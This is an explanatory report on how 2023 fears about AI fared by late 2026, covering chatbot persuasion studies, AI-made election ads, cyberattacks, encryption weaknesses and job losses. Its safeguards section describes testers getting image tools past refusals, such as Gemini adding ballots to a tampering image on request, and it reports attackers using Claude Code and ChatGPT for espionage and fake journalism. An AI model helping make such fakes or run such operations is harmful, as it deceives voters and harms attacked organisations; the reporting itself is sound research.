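The people who consume the most misinformation generally go looking for it, so extra supply mostly reaches people who already agree with it. Simon and Altay were already sceptical in 2023, and they limited their argument to broadly democratic countries. An average effect close to zero also does not rule out an effect in a very close race. But wrecking elections, as forecast, would have required a much larger effect, and none of that size appeared in 2024.

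### What a conversation with a chatbot can do

Unlike an advertisement, which gives everyone the same message, a chatbot can answer a particular voter's objection. Several experiments suggest that this makes a considerable difference. Simon and Altay cite studies in which conversations with language models weakened belief in conspiracy theories, eased worries about a vaccine and reduced prejudice against undocumented immigrants.

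The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain and 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. A typical persuasive conversation moved people's agreement by a little over 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive combination of methods moved it by about 16. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many forecasters had feared most, added much less.

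Opinions about candidates were harder to shift in the United States than elsewhere. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates.

| Election | Participants | Shift among people who favoured the other side |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | About 2,300 | 3.9 points out of 100 towards Harris; 1.5 towards Trump |
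| Canada, 2025 | About 1,500 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | About 2,100 | About 10 points |

The shift towards Harris was roughly four times what researchers had measured for video advertisements in earlier presidential elections. But the shift was in how people rated the candidates, and someone can rate a candidate four points higher and still vote for the opponent.

Simon and Altay took some comfort from signs that chatbots persuade by supplying facts. In one experiment, a model that talked people out of false conspiracy theories could not talk them out of a true one, the CIA's MKUltra programme. Hackenburg and colleagues' findings are less reassuring. Their models also persuaded by making many factual claims, but the methods that made the models more persuasive made those claims less accurate, and a voter given twenty specific claims in five minutes cannot check them all.

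So the third step is easier than research on advertising implied, at least when people sit through the conversation. The experimenters paid participants to do that, whereas a campaign would have to find voters willing to argue with its chatbot. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If all of them had used a chatbot as persuasive as the pro-Harris model, the average shift across all adults would have been about 0.3 points (0.08 × 3.9).

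That obstacle is much lower for the companies that run popular chatbots, because they already have the audience. A company that quietly instructed its model to favour one party would not need to buy advertisements. None of the evidence from 2024 or 2026 shows a company doing this. For now, ordinary mistakes are the better-documented problem. Most people who ask chatbots about politics want facts, such as the date of an election. An audit that Bode and Groome describe found that most models gave correct answers about 92% to 95% of the time when asked when, where and how to vote. Accuracy was lower in Spanish than in English. Even a small error rate could send some voters to the wrong place.

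### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, identified AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and having its staff look for synthetic images. It had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the whole 2024 cycle. The table gives the project's counts for 2026 and the total that *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported after the vote.

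| Date of report | AI-made ads found | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| Mid-October | 220 | Over $137 million |
| 12 November | No count given | $187 million |

The final figure is more than 3,000 times the one for 2024. Part of the increase may come from people looking harder, and all the counts are too low. In the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, co-director Michael Franz said his team caught obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back, but missed subtler uses of AI.

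Campaigns also spent most of the money on airtime, not on AI. By mid-October they had spent an average of about $620,000 on each ad, which illustrates how little the cost of making a fake matters when its maker has to pay for an audience. Many of these campaigns would presumably have bought the same airtime for filmed ads.

Not all the ads were deceptive, but only 27% carried a label saying that they used AI, according to Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. Only 30 states required such a label. In a poll Greenwood describes, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable to fake a video of an opponent saying something they never said. Campaigns made such videos anyway, so the fear of embarrassment that had restrained creators in 2024 seems to have weakened.

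The Texas Senate race was the clearest case. PolitiFact reported that in one ad, a lifelike AI copy of the Democrat, James Talarico, declared that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". The group responsible, Citizens for Sanity, posted six ads within several days that used AI-made content to mock him. His Republican opponent, Ken Paxton, later released an ad in which a synthetic Talarico delivered remarks the real one had made, with some wording changed and some context missing. That kind of ad is hard to classify, because an editor could have made much the same attack with real clips.

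Talarico won. NPR's account of the midterms, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), describes heavy Republican losses. Deck reported that Republican-affiliated groups had placed 90% of the AI-made ads. Republican strategists told NPR that campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

These results rule out the idea that AI-made ads can win an election for a party when conditions strongly favor its opponent. They don't show that the ads had no effect, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without them, and the side that spent the most on AI was losing for other reasons. To measure the effect, a researcher would have to show the ads to some voters and not to others, as in the older experiments on advertising. Those experiments are a better reason than the Texas result to think the effect was small.

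#### Safeguards and a false newsroom

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested whether AI companies' safeguards would stop people from making election fakes. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests run from February to August and again in October. The researchers first posed as people who denied election results and pressed six chatbots to endorse false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud. All six refused every time, though some made small factual errors in their replies.

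Requests for pictures, video and sound went much worse. Every tool the researchers tried produced convincing fakes, including a police raid that never happened and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots failed to recognise the fakes as AI-made, even those they had generated themselves. Some refusals were easy to get around. For example, Runway, a video and image tool, drew a person tampering with mail but left out the ballots, and Google's Gemini added them when the researchers asked.

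By October OpenAI had improved its safeguards, and ChatGPT answered such requests with cartoons. Two other products had become more permissive. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta's AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. The tests leave little doubt that anyone could make election fakes in 2026, but they don't measure how many people saw or believed them.

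An Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped is more troubling because it found a way to distribute its content. Operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write stories under their names, then placed almost 100 of the stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, who said the articles "looked and felt and read authentic". Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that AI makes false content easier to produce but not easier to spread. In this case fluent writing also helped the content spread, because editors who accepted the articles gave them the outlets' readers and reputation.

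The operation was still small by the standards of state propaganda, and a hundred articles in minor outlets may have had few readers. OpenAI discovered it because the operatives were using OpenAI's product. The company could not have monitored them in the same way if they had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

### Fakes that nobody counts

Counts of deepfakes include only those that someone noticed. If journalists found one in ten of the AI-made items in 2024, there were 780 in total, not the 78 that *WIRED* recorded. The German Marshall Fund listed 133 over a somewhat longer period, which suggests that journalists and researchers were finding similar numbers, but not that they were finding everything. Fact-checkers would probably notice a fake that reached ten million people, but they might miss one that spread through private messages or appeared in a town without a newspaper.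 Undetected fakes are therefore more likely to have mattered in local elections than in the national ones that forecasters worried about.

Fraud is even less visible in these databases, and the argument about bottlenecks does not apply to it in the same way. A criminal who clones a woman's voice to ask her father for money only has to reach the father, which takes a phone call. A more convincing fake also helps the criminal directly, because the father has no partisan reason to believe it. Kapoor and Narayanan found four deepfake videos of politicians in financial scams among the 78 cases, and set them aside as a different problem. They were right to separate the two, so the failure of the election forecast is no reason to dismiss the forecast about scams.

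AI can also do damage without a successful fake, by giving people a reason to doubt real evidence. During the 2024 campaign, a viral claim held that photographs of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris were AI-made because the crowd did not appear in the reflection on her plane. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane was angled away from the crowd and that thousands of people had been there. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a real and embarrassing recording as one of them, an advantage researchers call the *liar's dividend*. Nate Persily of Stanford considers this a greater harm than people being fooled, according to *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026).

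Kapoor and Narayanan also accept that the liar's dividend is a real danger, but a database of fakes cannot measure it. Measuring it would require a comparable list of genuine recordings that people rejected as fake, which nobody has compiled. In the Harris case, other photographs and thousands of witnesses confirmed that the picture was real, but a single recording of a private conversation would have no such support.

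A slow loss of trust is even harder to attribute to AI. Walker reports that Americans' confidence in politicians and institutions was already falling, and Persily thinks AI is making the trend worse. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies covering more than 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that participants were good at spotting false news but too ready to reject true news. If that is the more common mistake, warnings about deepfakes could lead people to reject more true news. Labeling synthetic ads would not prevent another possible effect, which Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, raised with Walker. She suggested that a viewer who knows an ad is synthetic may still come away disliking the person in it.

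## Whether AI made cyberattacks a crisis

Limits on people's attention blunted AI propaganda, but they offer little protection against hackers, because many cyberattacks work without fooling anyone. Axios put cyberattacks first among its five disaster fears in 2023, and they were Amodei's biggest near-term worry. By December 2026, AI was finding software flaws faster than people could fix them, and attackers had used it for most of the work in at least one spying campaign. Attackers were also exploiting more flaws than in 2025. The evidence that damage rose to match is much weaker.

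### How an attack runs

A typical attack on software has four steps. The attacker finds a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets outsiders do something the program's owner never intended, and writes an *exploit*, code that takes advantage of that flaw. The attacker then uses the exploit to get into a computer system and does damage, such as by stealing files or locking them until the owner pays a ransom. Some criminals skip the first two steps and trick an employee into giving up a password.

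Defenders look for the same flaws. Anyone who finds one can report it to the program's maintainers, who write a correction called a *patch*, which users then have to install. Security researchers call a flaw a *zero-day* if attackers exploit it before the maintainers know it exists, because the maintainers have had no days to fix it.

| Step | How AI could help attackers | How AI could help defenders |
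|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | It searches more code than a human team could read | It does the same search before the program goes on sale |
| Writing an exploit | Less skilled people can do it | Maintainers can confirm that a flaw is real and urgent |
| Getting in | A small team can pursue many targets at once | Security staff notice unusual activity sooner |
| Doing damage | Thieves sort stolen data faster | Staff isolate and restore affected machines faster |

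An attacker needs only one flaw on one unpatched machine, while defenders have to patch every machine. But attackers can't use a flaw once everyone has patched it, so a thorough search by defenders could eventually leave attackers with little to exploit. Much of the argument about AI and cybersecurity is over how long that would take.

### From snippets of code to whole operations

In 2023 chatbots could already write malicious code, but they could do little with it on their own. AI had not yet run any known attack, so forecasters were extrapolating from the pace of progress.

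In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described a real spying operation that the company had detected and stopped. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 80% to 90% of the work, from scouting targets to gathering stolen data. Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored them. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, but broke into only a small number (Qasim, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, 2025).

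The saving in labour is more worrying than the number of victims. If people do only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could run five to ten times as many operations, assuming their part takes as long as before. But the percentage comes only from Anthropic, and it measures how the work was divided rather than how often the attacks succeeded. People also directed this campaign, unlike the incidents in which AI agents acted on real systems without instruction.

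In May 2026 the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first case it knew of in which an attacker had a zero-day exploit that AI had probably developed. The attackers were criminals who planned to use it against many targets at once, but Google discovered the flaw and may have stopped them. Google did not believe they had used its own model, Gemini, according to a Fortune report quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. If that is right, Google would have missed the plot had it monitored only its own users.

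By November, McMillan (2026) was describing "relentless AI-driven cyberattacks" in *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, and said that firms that help victims recover were turning away work. This is good evidence that the people who defend computers were under strain, though part of their workload came from the many new patches.

### Stronger models for approved users

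Anthropic delayed the wider release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it feared attackers would use it. On 7 April it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source developers access to Mythos so they can look for flaws in critical software. This resembles the licensing Altman proposed in 2023, except that Anthropic decides who qualifies.

Limited release gives defenders a head start of probably only six to seven months, the lag that Epoch AI estimated for open-weight models. Companies also cannot solve the problem by restricting a few specialised products. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) pointed out that general-purpose models can excel at finding flaws even though nobody built them for it.

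### A hundred thousand flaws

Security researchers give each publicly known vulnerability a number in a shared catalogue called CVE. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for 2026 by 13 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The 2026 count had already exceeded a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for the full year, cited in Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* (2026).

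Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge in recorded vulnerabilities to people searching code with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds other causes, including growth in the amount of software and catalogue staff working through a backlog. It also warns that a higher count does not necessarily mean more risk. The flaws were there before anyone recorded them, and finding one makes a program safer if its maintainers fix it in time. Trend Micro, which sells security products, notes that the share of flaws rated critical has roughly halved.

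What matters more is how many flaws attackers use. VulnCheck says this share has stayed near 1.4%, which sounds reassuring until it is multiplied by the total:

- 2025: 48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 670 exploited flaws
- 2026, to mid-November: 100,222 × 0.014 ≈ 1,400 exploited flaws

VulnCheck's actual count for 2026 was 1,363 with six weeks of the year left. The total number of flaws doubled while the share used against real targets held steady, so about twice as many were being used in attacks.

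The increase could be even larger. CyberScoop reported that VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 422, or 1%, of the more than 40,000 flaws published in 2025. The 2026 figure is more than three times that, but it may include older flaws that attackers have just begun to use, while the 422 covers only flaws published in 2025.

Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate the share of catalogued flaws that have been exploited. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, so the catalogue would have grown even if nobody had found flaws any faster. That growth makes the exploited share look smaller, so it is safer to compare the number of exploited flaws from year to year.

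Google makes such a comparison, according to *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026). Google's count of exploited flaws, 18 a month, is much narrower than VulnCheck's but has also risen.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws a month, Google | 10.5 | 18 (January to August) | Up 71% |
| Exploited zero-days a month, Google | 8 | 11 (January to August) | Up 38% |
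| Median time from publication to exploitation, VulnCheck | 120 days | 80 days (first half) | Down 33% |

Zero-days rose more slowly than exploited flaws in general, which suggests that AI did not mainly help attackers discover secret flaws, and that they gained more from flaws other people had published. A VulnCheck researcher reached a similar view in July. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws AI had discovered, and that AI was so far helping research more than exploitation. However, neither count can include zero-days that nobody has noticed.

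Attackers are also moving faster, though estimates differ widely. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). VulnCheck's median was 80 days, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of flaws. CrowdStrike, another security company, looked at attacks for which someone had published sample exploit code and found that 88% began within 48 hours of the code appearing. AI is adding to the supply of such code, but Peterson (2026) found in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that much of what people post is fake or contains no exploit.

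Defenders of medical software can have little time to respond once a flaw is published. An estimated 100,000 medical providers keep patient records in OpenEMR, a free program. In November 2026 VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR and set up decoy copies of the program in seven countries. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, although these came from only 12 internet addresses. The US government's list of exploited flaws included none of the five flaws, so a clinic that relied on the list would have had no warning. The speed of the attacks alone does not prove that the attackers used AI.

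None of these figures measures damage, which can vary from a flaw that earns a criminal nothing to one that shuts down a hospital network. The counts also miss many frauds that involve no software flaw, such as scams that use a cloned voice. Losses from ransomware and fraud would be a more direct measure, but a rise in them would be hard to attribute to AI because victims often don't know what tools the attackers used. There is therefore good evidence for the forecast that attacks would "explode" if it means that exploited flaws would roughly double, but much weaker evidence if it means that losses would rise by a similar amount.

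### Whether AI favours defence

Google's Francis deSouza expects defenders to win in the long run. He argues that software will be harder to exploit than ever once developers use AI to check code as they write it, but that the transition creates "a critical window of risk". The danger during that window depends on how quickly people fix the flaws AI finds.

Project Glasswing offers a partial test, because Anthropic keeps a public record of the flaws it has found in open-source software. The table's September figures come from Garrity (2026), *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, and its later figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

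| Status | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 fixes. By November, maintainers had fixed only 0.6% of the total, but Anthropic had not yet told them about most of the flaws. In September, 2,096 of the flaws it had reported to them were still open, which means they had fixed about 9% of those they knew about. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, put the number of open reports in November at 4,866, so repairs were falling behind and the share had dropped to about 4%.

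VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and has criticised Glasswing from the start. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's figures against Anthropic's and accepted only part of the criticism. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly patch flaws they find in their own products, and those fixes don't appear in the public record, so the total could be much higher than 217. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, so most of the delay had not yet led to known attacks.

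There are too few analysts to check and patch all the flaws AI can find, as Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explains. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. Since late October, they have required minor flaws to be reported publicly so that more volunteers can help. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has had more success with AI, using it to find and fix hundreds of problems in a single release cycle.

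AI probably already helps defenders more than attackers where an organisation has engineers to write patches and can send them to users automatically. Attackers are more likely to benefit when the target is a small clinic, which has to wait for someone else's patch and then find time to install it. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted defenders to search hospital software for flaws before criminals did. AI has made that search much cheaper, but many hospitals still lack the staff and money to make the repairs.

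### The November 2026 outages

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, a series of failures hit large American institutions, and many people suspected an attack. Microsoft's email service went down worldwide. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign electronic intelligence, also had trouble.

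*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan blamed a software bug. Whittaker, who has covered security for more than a decade, wrote in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?* (2026) that an attack is almost never the cause of a big outage. He blamed decades of underinvestment in computer systems.

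AI may have contributed indirectly to at least one failure. In October it helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and the authorities urged everyone to patch quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems, including the NSA's, did not restart properly after the patching. The NSA mentioned only routine maintenance. If Clayton is right, the patching took down a classified network there, and no attacker was involved.

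A real break-in also occurred that month, at the CIA. An anonymous source told the Associated Press that it affected a system for analysing publicly available information and exposed nothing classified. It was not clear who was responsible.

### Weaknesses in encryption

An ordinary software flaw affects one program, but a weakness in an encryption method can affect every program that uses it. RSA, one of the oldest methods still in use, relies on the difficulty of splitting very large numbers into their prime factors. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found ways to forge signatures made with 1024-bit RSA keys and to factor those keys with fewer resources than before. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that 1024-bit keys survive mainly in older systems and that keys of 2048 bits or more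 remain secure.

In July, Anthropic's Mythos had found a more dramatic weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme that experts had examined for two years as a possible American standard. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), Mythos worked largely alone for about 60 hours and cut the effort needed to break the smallest test version by a factor of about 67 million, from about 2^64 operations to 2^38. HAWK's designers withdrew it. This was a clear success for defence, because AI exposed the weakness before the scheme could become a standard.

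On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption already in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to newer methods faster. The announcement followed days of rumours that AI had broken 2048-bit RSA. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026).

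Outsiders cannot fully judge the danger because the companies have not published the findings behind the warning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces the warning to private work at OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the papers Anthropic released on 30 November. The attack in those papers beats older methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Google and Mozilla nevertheless announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a standard that protects many web connections. Replacing an encryption method everywhere can take years, and a spy who copies encrypted messages now may be able to read them once someone breaks the encryption.

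## Whether AI has displaced workers on a large scale

Job losses are easier to check than most of the harms people feared in 2023, because governments count jobs every month. By the end of 2026, AI had not caused mass unemployment in the United States. Employers had hired fewer young people for jobs that AI can partly do, but economists disagreed about how much of that decline AI had caused.

### How economists score exposure

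Two publications from March 2023 supplied the best-known numbers. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, estimated that language models could affect at least 10% of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, and at least half the tasks of about 19%. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. Their figures measure *exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up or do. They calculated it in four steps:

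1. They took a list of 19,265 work tasks in 1,016 occupations from O*NET, a US database.
2. Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without lowering its quality.
3. A task scored 1 if a chatbot alone could do this, 0.5 if it would take extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise.
4. They averaged the scores for each occupation, giving its core tasks double weight, and counted the people who worked in it.

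Suppose a bookkeeper has ten equally important tasks, of which two score 1, four score 0.5 and four score 0. The job's exposure is (2 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 40%. It would be 20% if the extra software counted for nothing and 60% if it counted in full, though much of that software did not exist yet. By the human raters' scores, about 3% of workers had at least half their tasks exposed to a chatbot alone, but up to 49% did if all the extra software counted in full. The raters also knew language models better than they knew most of the jobs, and they and GPT-4 agreed on only about two-thirds of the scores.

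Four days after the date on the pause letter, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs published the other number, an estimate that AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation (Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues, *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*). They classed 13 of O*NET's 39 kinds of work activity as open to automation, assumed that AI could handle tasks up to level 4 on a 7-point difficulty scale, and left out jobs done mostly outdoors or by hand. On these assumptions, AI could do a quarter of the work in the United States and 18% worldwide.

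The estimate counts full-time equivalents, so four people who could each hand a quarter of their work to AI add up to one job, even if all four stay employed. Hatzius and colleagues expected AI to help most workers rather than replace them. For illustration, they assumed that it would replace people only in jobs with at least half their work exposed, which covered 7% of American employment. AI would complement another 63% and leave the remaining 30% unaffected.

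Neither publication forecast unemployment, and an exposure score alone cannot forecast it. If AI halves the time needed for half the work at a firm of ten accountants, the firm can do the same work with 7.5 accountants. It could dismiss two people, or wait for two to leave and not replace them. It could also cut its prices, win a third more business and keep everyone. The exposure score is the same in all three cases, because it doesn't measure how much new business lower prices would bring.

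### Young workers in the United States

The most influential later study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. It follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, mainly using the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compares employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with employment in June 2026.

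Total employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concluded that AI had not displaced workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

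The August 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* reported a 13% decline, but it used a different calculation that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. By the simpler measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers, not because young workers lost their jobs more often. The rate at which they left or lost jobs fell, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others. One possible reason for the drop in hiring is that AI is better at what people learn from textbooks than at what they learn from years of practice. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people used Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, not in those where people mostly used it to help with their own work. An explanation based on interest rates would not predict that pattern.

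But highly exposed occupations differ from others in many ways. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind employment in the least exposed fifth, after adjustment for various other causes.

| Adjusted for | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
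| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates, which rose sharply in 2022, explain almost none of the gap in these data. Education explains about half, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap is not statistically significant. The education result is hard to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

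A national survey shows a much smaller gap, which is a bigger reason for caution. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP records but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a gap too small to distinguish from zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, so some of the missing jobs may have moved to small businesses. Employment in exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, so some later decline was likely anyway. By November 2022, however, it had returned to its earlier level relative to other jobs, and it kept falling for more than three years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as proof that AI was the cause.

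### Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) instead uses a survey to identify which workers use AI. The survey, conducted in late 2024, covered 25,000 Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, teaching and software development, at 7,000 workplaces. The study links their answers to government records of pay and hours, then compares how these changed for workers who adopted chatbots and for similar workers who did not.

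Two years after ChatGPT's release, the changes were practically the same, and the results rule out an average effect on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction. This was true even of people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains.

Employment of young people in exposed occupations fell in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut back on young workers any more than other workplaces did. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms buy AI and then stop hiring juniors. Labour law is unlikely to explain the difference from the American findings, since hiring and firing cost about as little in Denmark as in the United States.

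The Danish comparison could still miss some job losses caused by AI. A firm that has not adopted AI might stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work soon, or shrink because it loses customers to a firm that uses AI. The study counts such workplaces as unaffected. Its records also end in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot rather than as an agent that could work alone for hours. The American gap has widened since then, so an effect that was absent in Denmark in 2024 could have appeared by 2026.

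Other research from 2026 is mixed. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Tucker's study of US government records found a pattern consistent with theirs, and another study found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed graduates in California. But Lambert and Schindler found, using online profiles and job advertisements, that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI exposure and lost jobs.

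### Jobs in late 2026

In November 2026, the US unemployment rate was 4.0%. In 2025, Amodei had predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so the forecast has not failed yet, but the rate has stayed below 5% since September 2021.

Low unemployment made the job market look healthier than it was. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell only because about 178,000 people left the workforce. People who stop looking for work, including young people, do not count as unemployed.

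AI is only one possible cause of the weak hiring. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation. Irwin's *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (2026) reports that openings rose in October, led by finance and professional services, two fields that AI would be expected to threaten. Openings are weaker evidence than hires, though, because AI makes it easier for employers to advertise jobs they may not fill.

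### 208,000 layoffs

Goldman Sachs has counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That is a large number of people, but it covers 42 months:

- 208,000 / 42 ≈ 5,000 layoffs a month;
- 5,000 / 1,600,000 ≈ 0.3% of all layoffs.

US employers laid off 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026). Even if every company that blamed AI was right about the cause, AI accounted for about three in every thousand of those layoffs. Employers also hired 5.4 million people that month.

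The monthly figures vary widely around the average. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, keeps a separate count of cuts that employers announce. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026, but for only 1,265 in October. In November AI "was back in a big way", the firm's Andy Challenger said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Employers announced 75,321 cuts that month and attributed 28% of them, or about 21,000, to AI, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). AI's ability to replace people is unlikely to have fallen and risen so sharply within months, so the count probably follows the timing of a few big corporate announcements, some of which describe plans that will take years.

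Companies can exaggerate AI's role in layoffs. A firm with poor sales may prefer to tell investors that it is modernising. It may also dismiss people to pay for AI that cannot yet do their work. Andy Challenger said in April that the money for these jobs was going to AI, whether or not AI was replacing the workers. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, also doubts that automation explains the layoffs, because there is little evidence that AI has made workplaces more productive.

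The count can also be too low because it leaves out jobs that companies stop filling. This omission is serious because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers reduced their young workforce by hiring less, not by dismissing people. Goldman's economists used a model to try to estimate the whole effect. As of June, they put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the industries that AI affects, more than twice the number of layoffs for which companies cited AI. They see the damage mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs.

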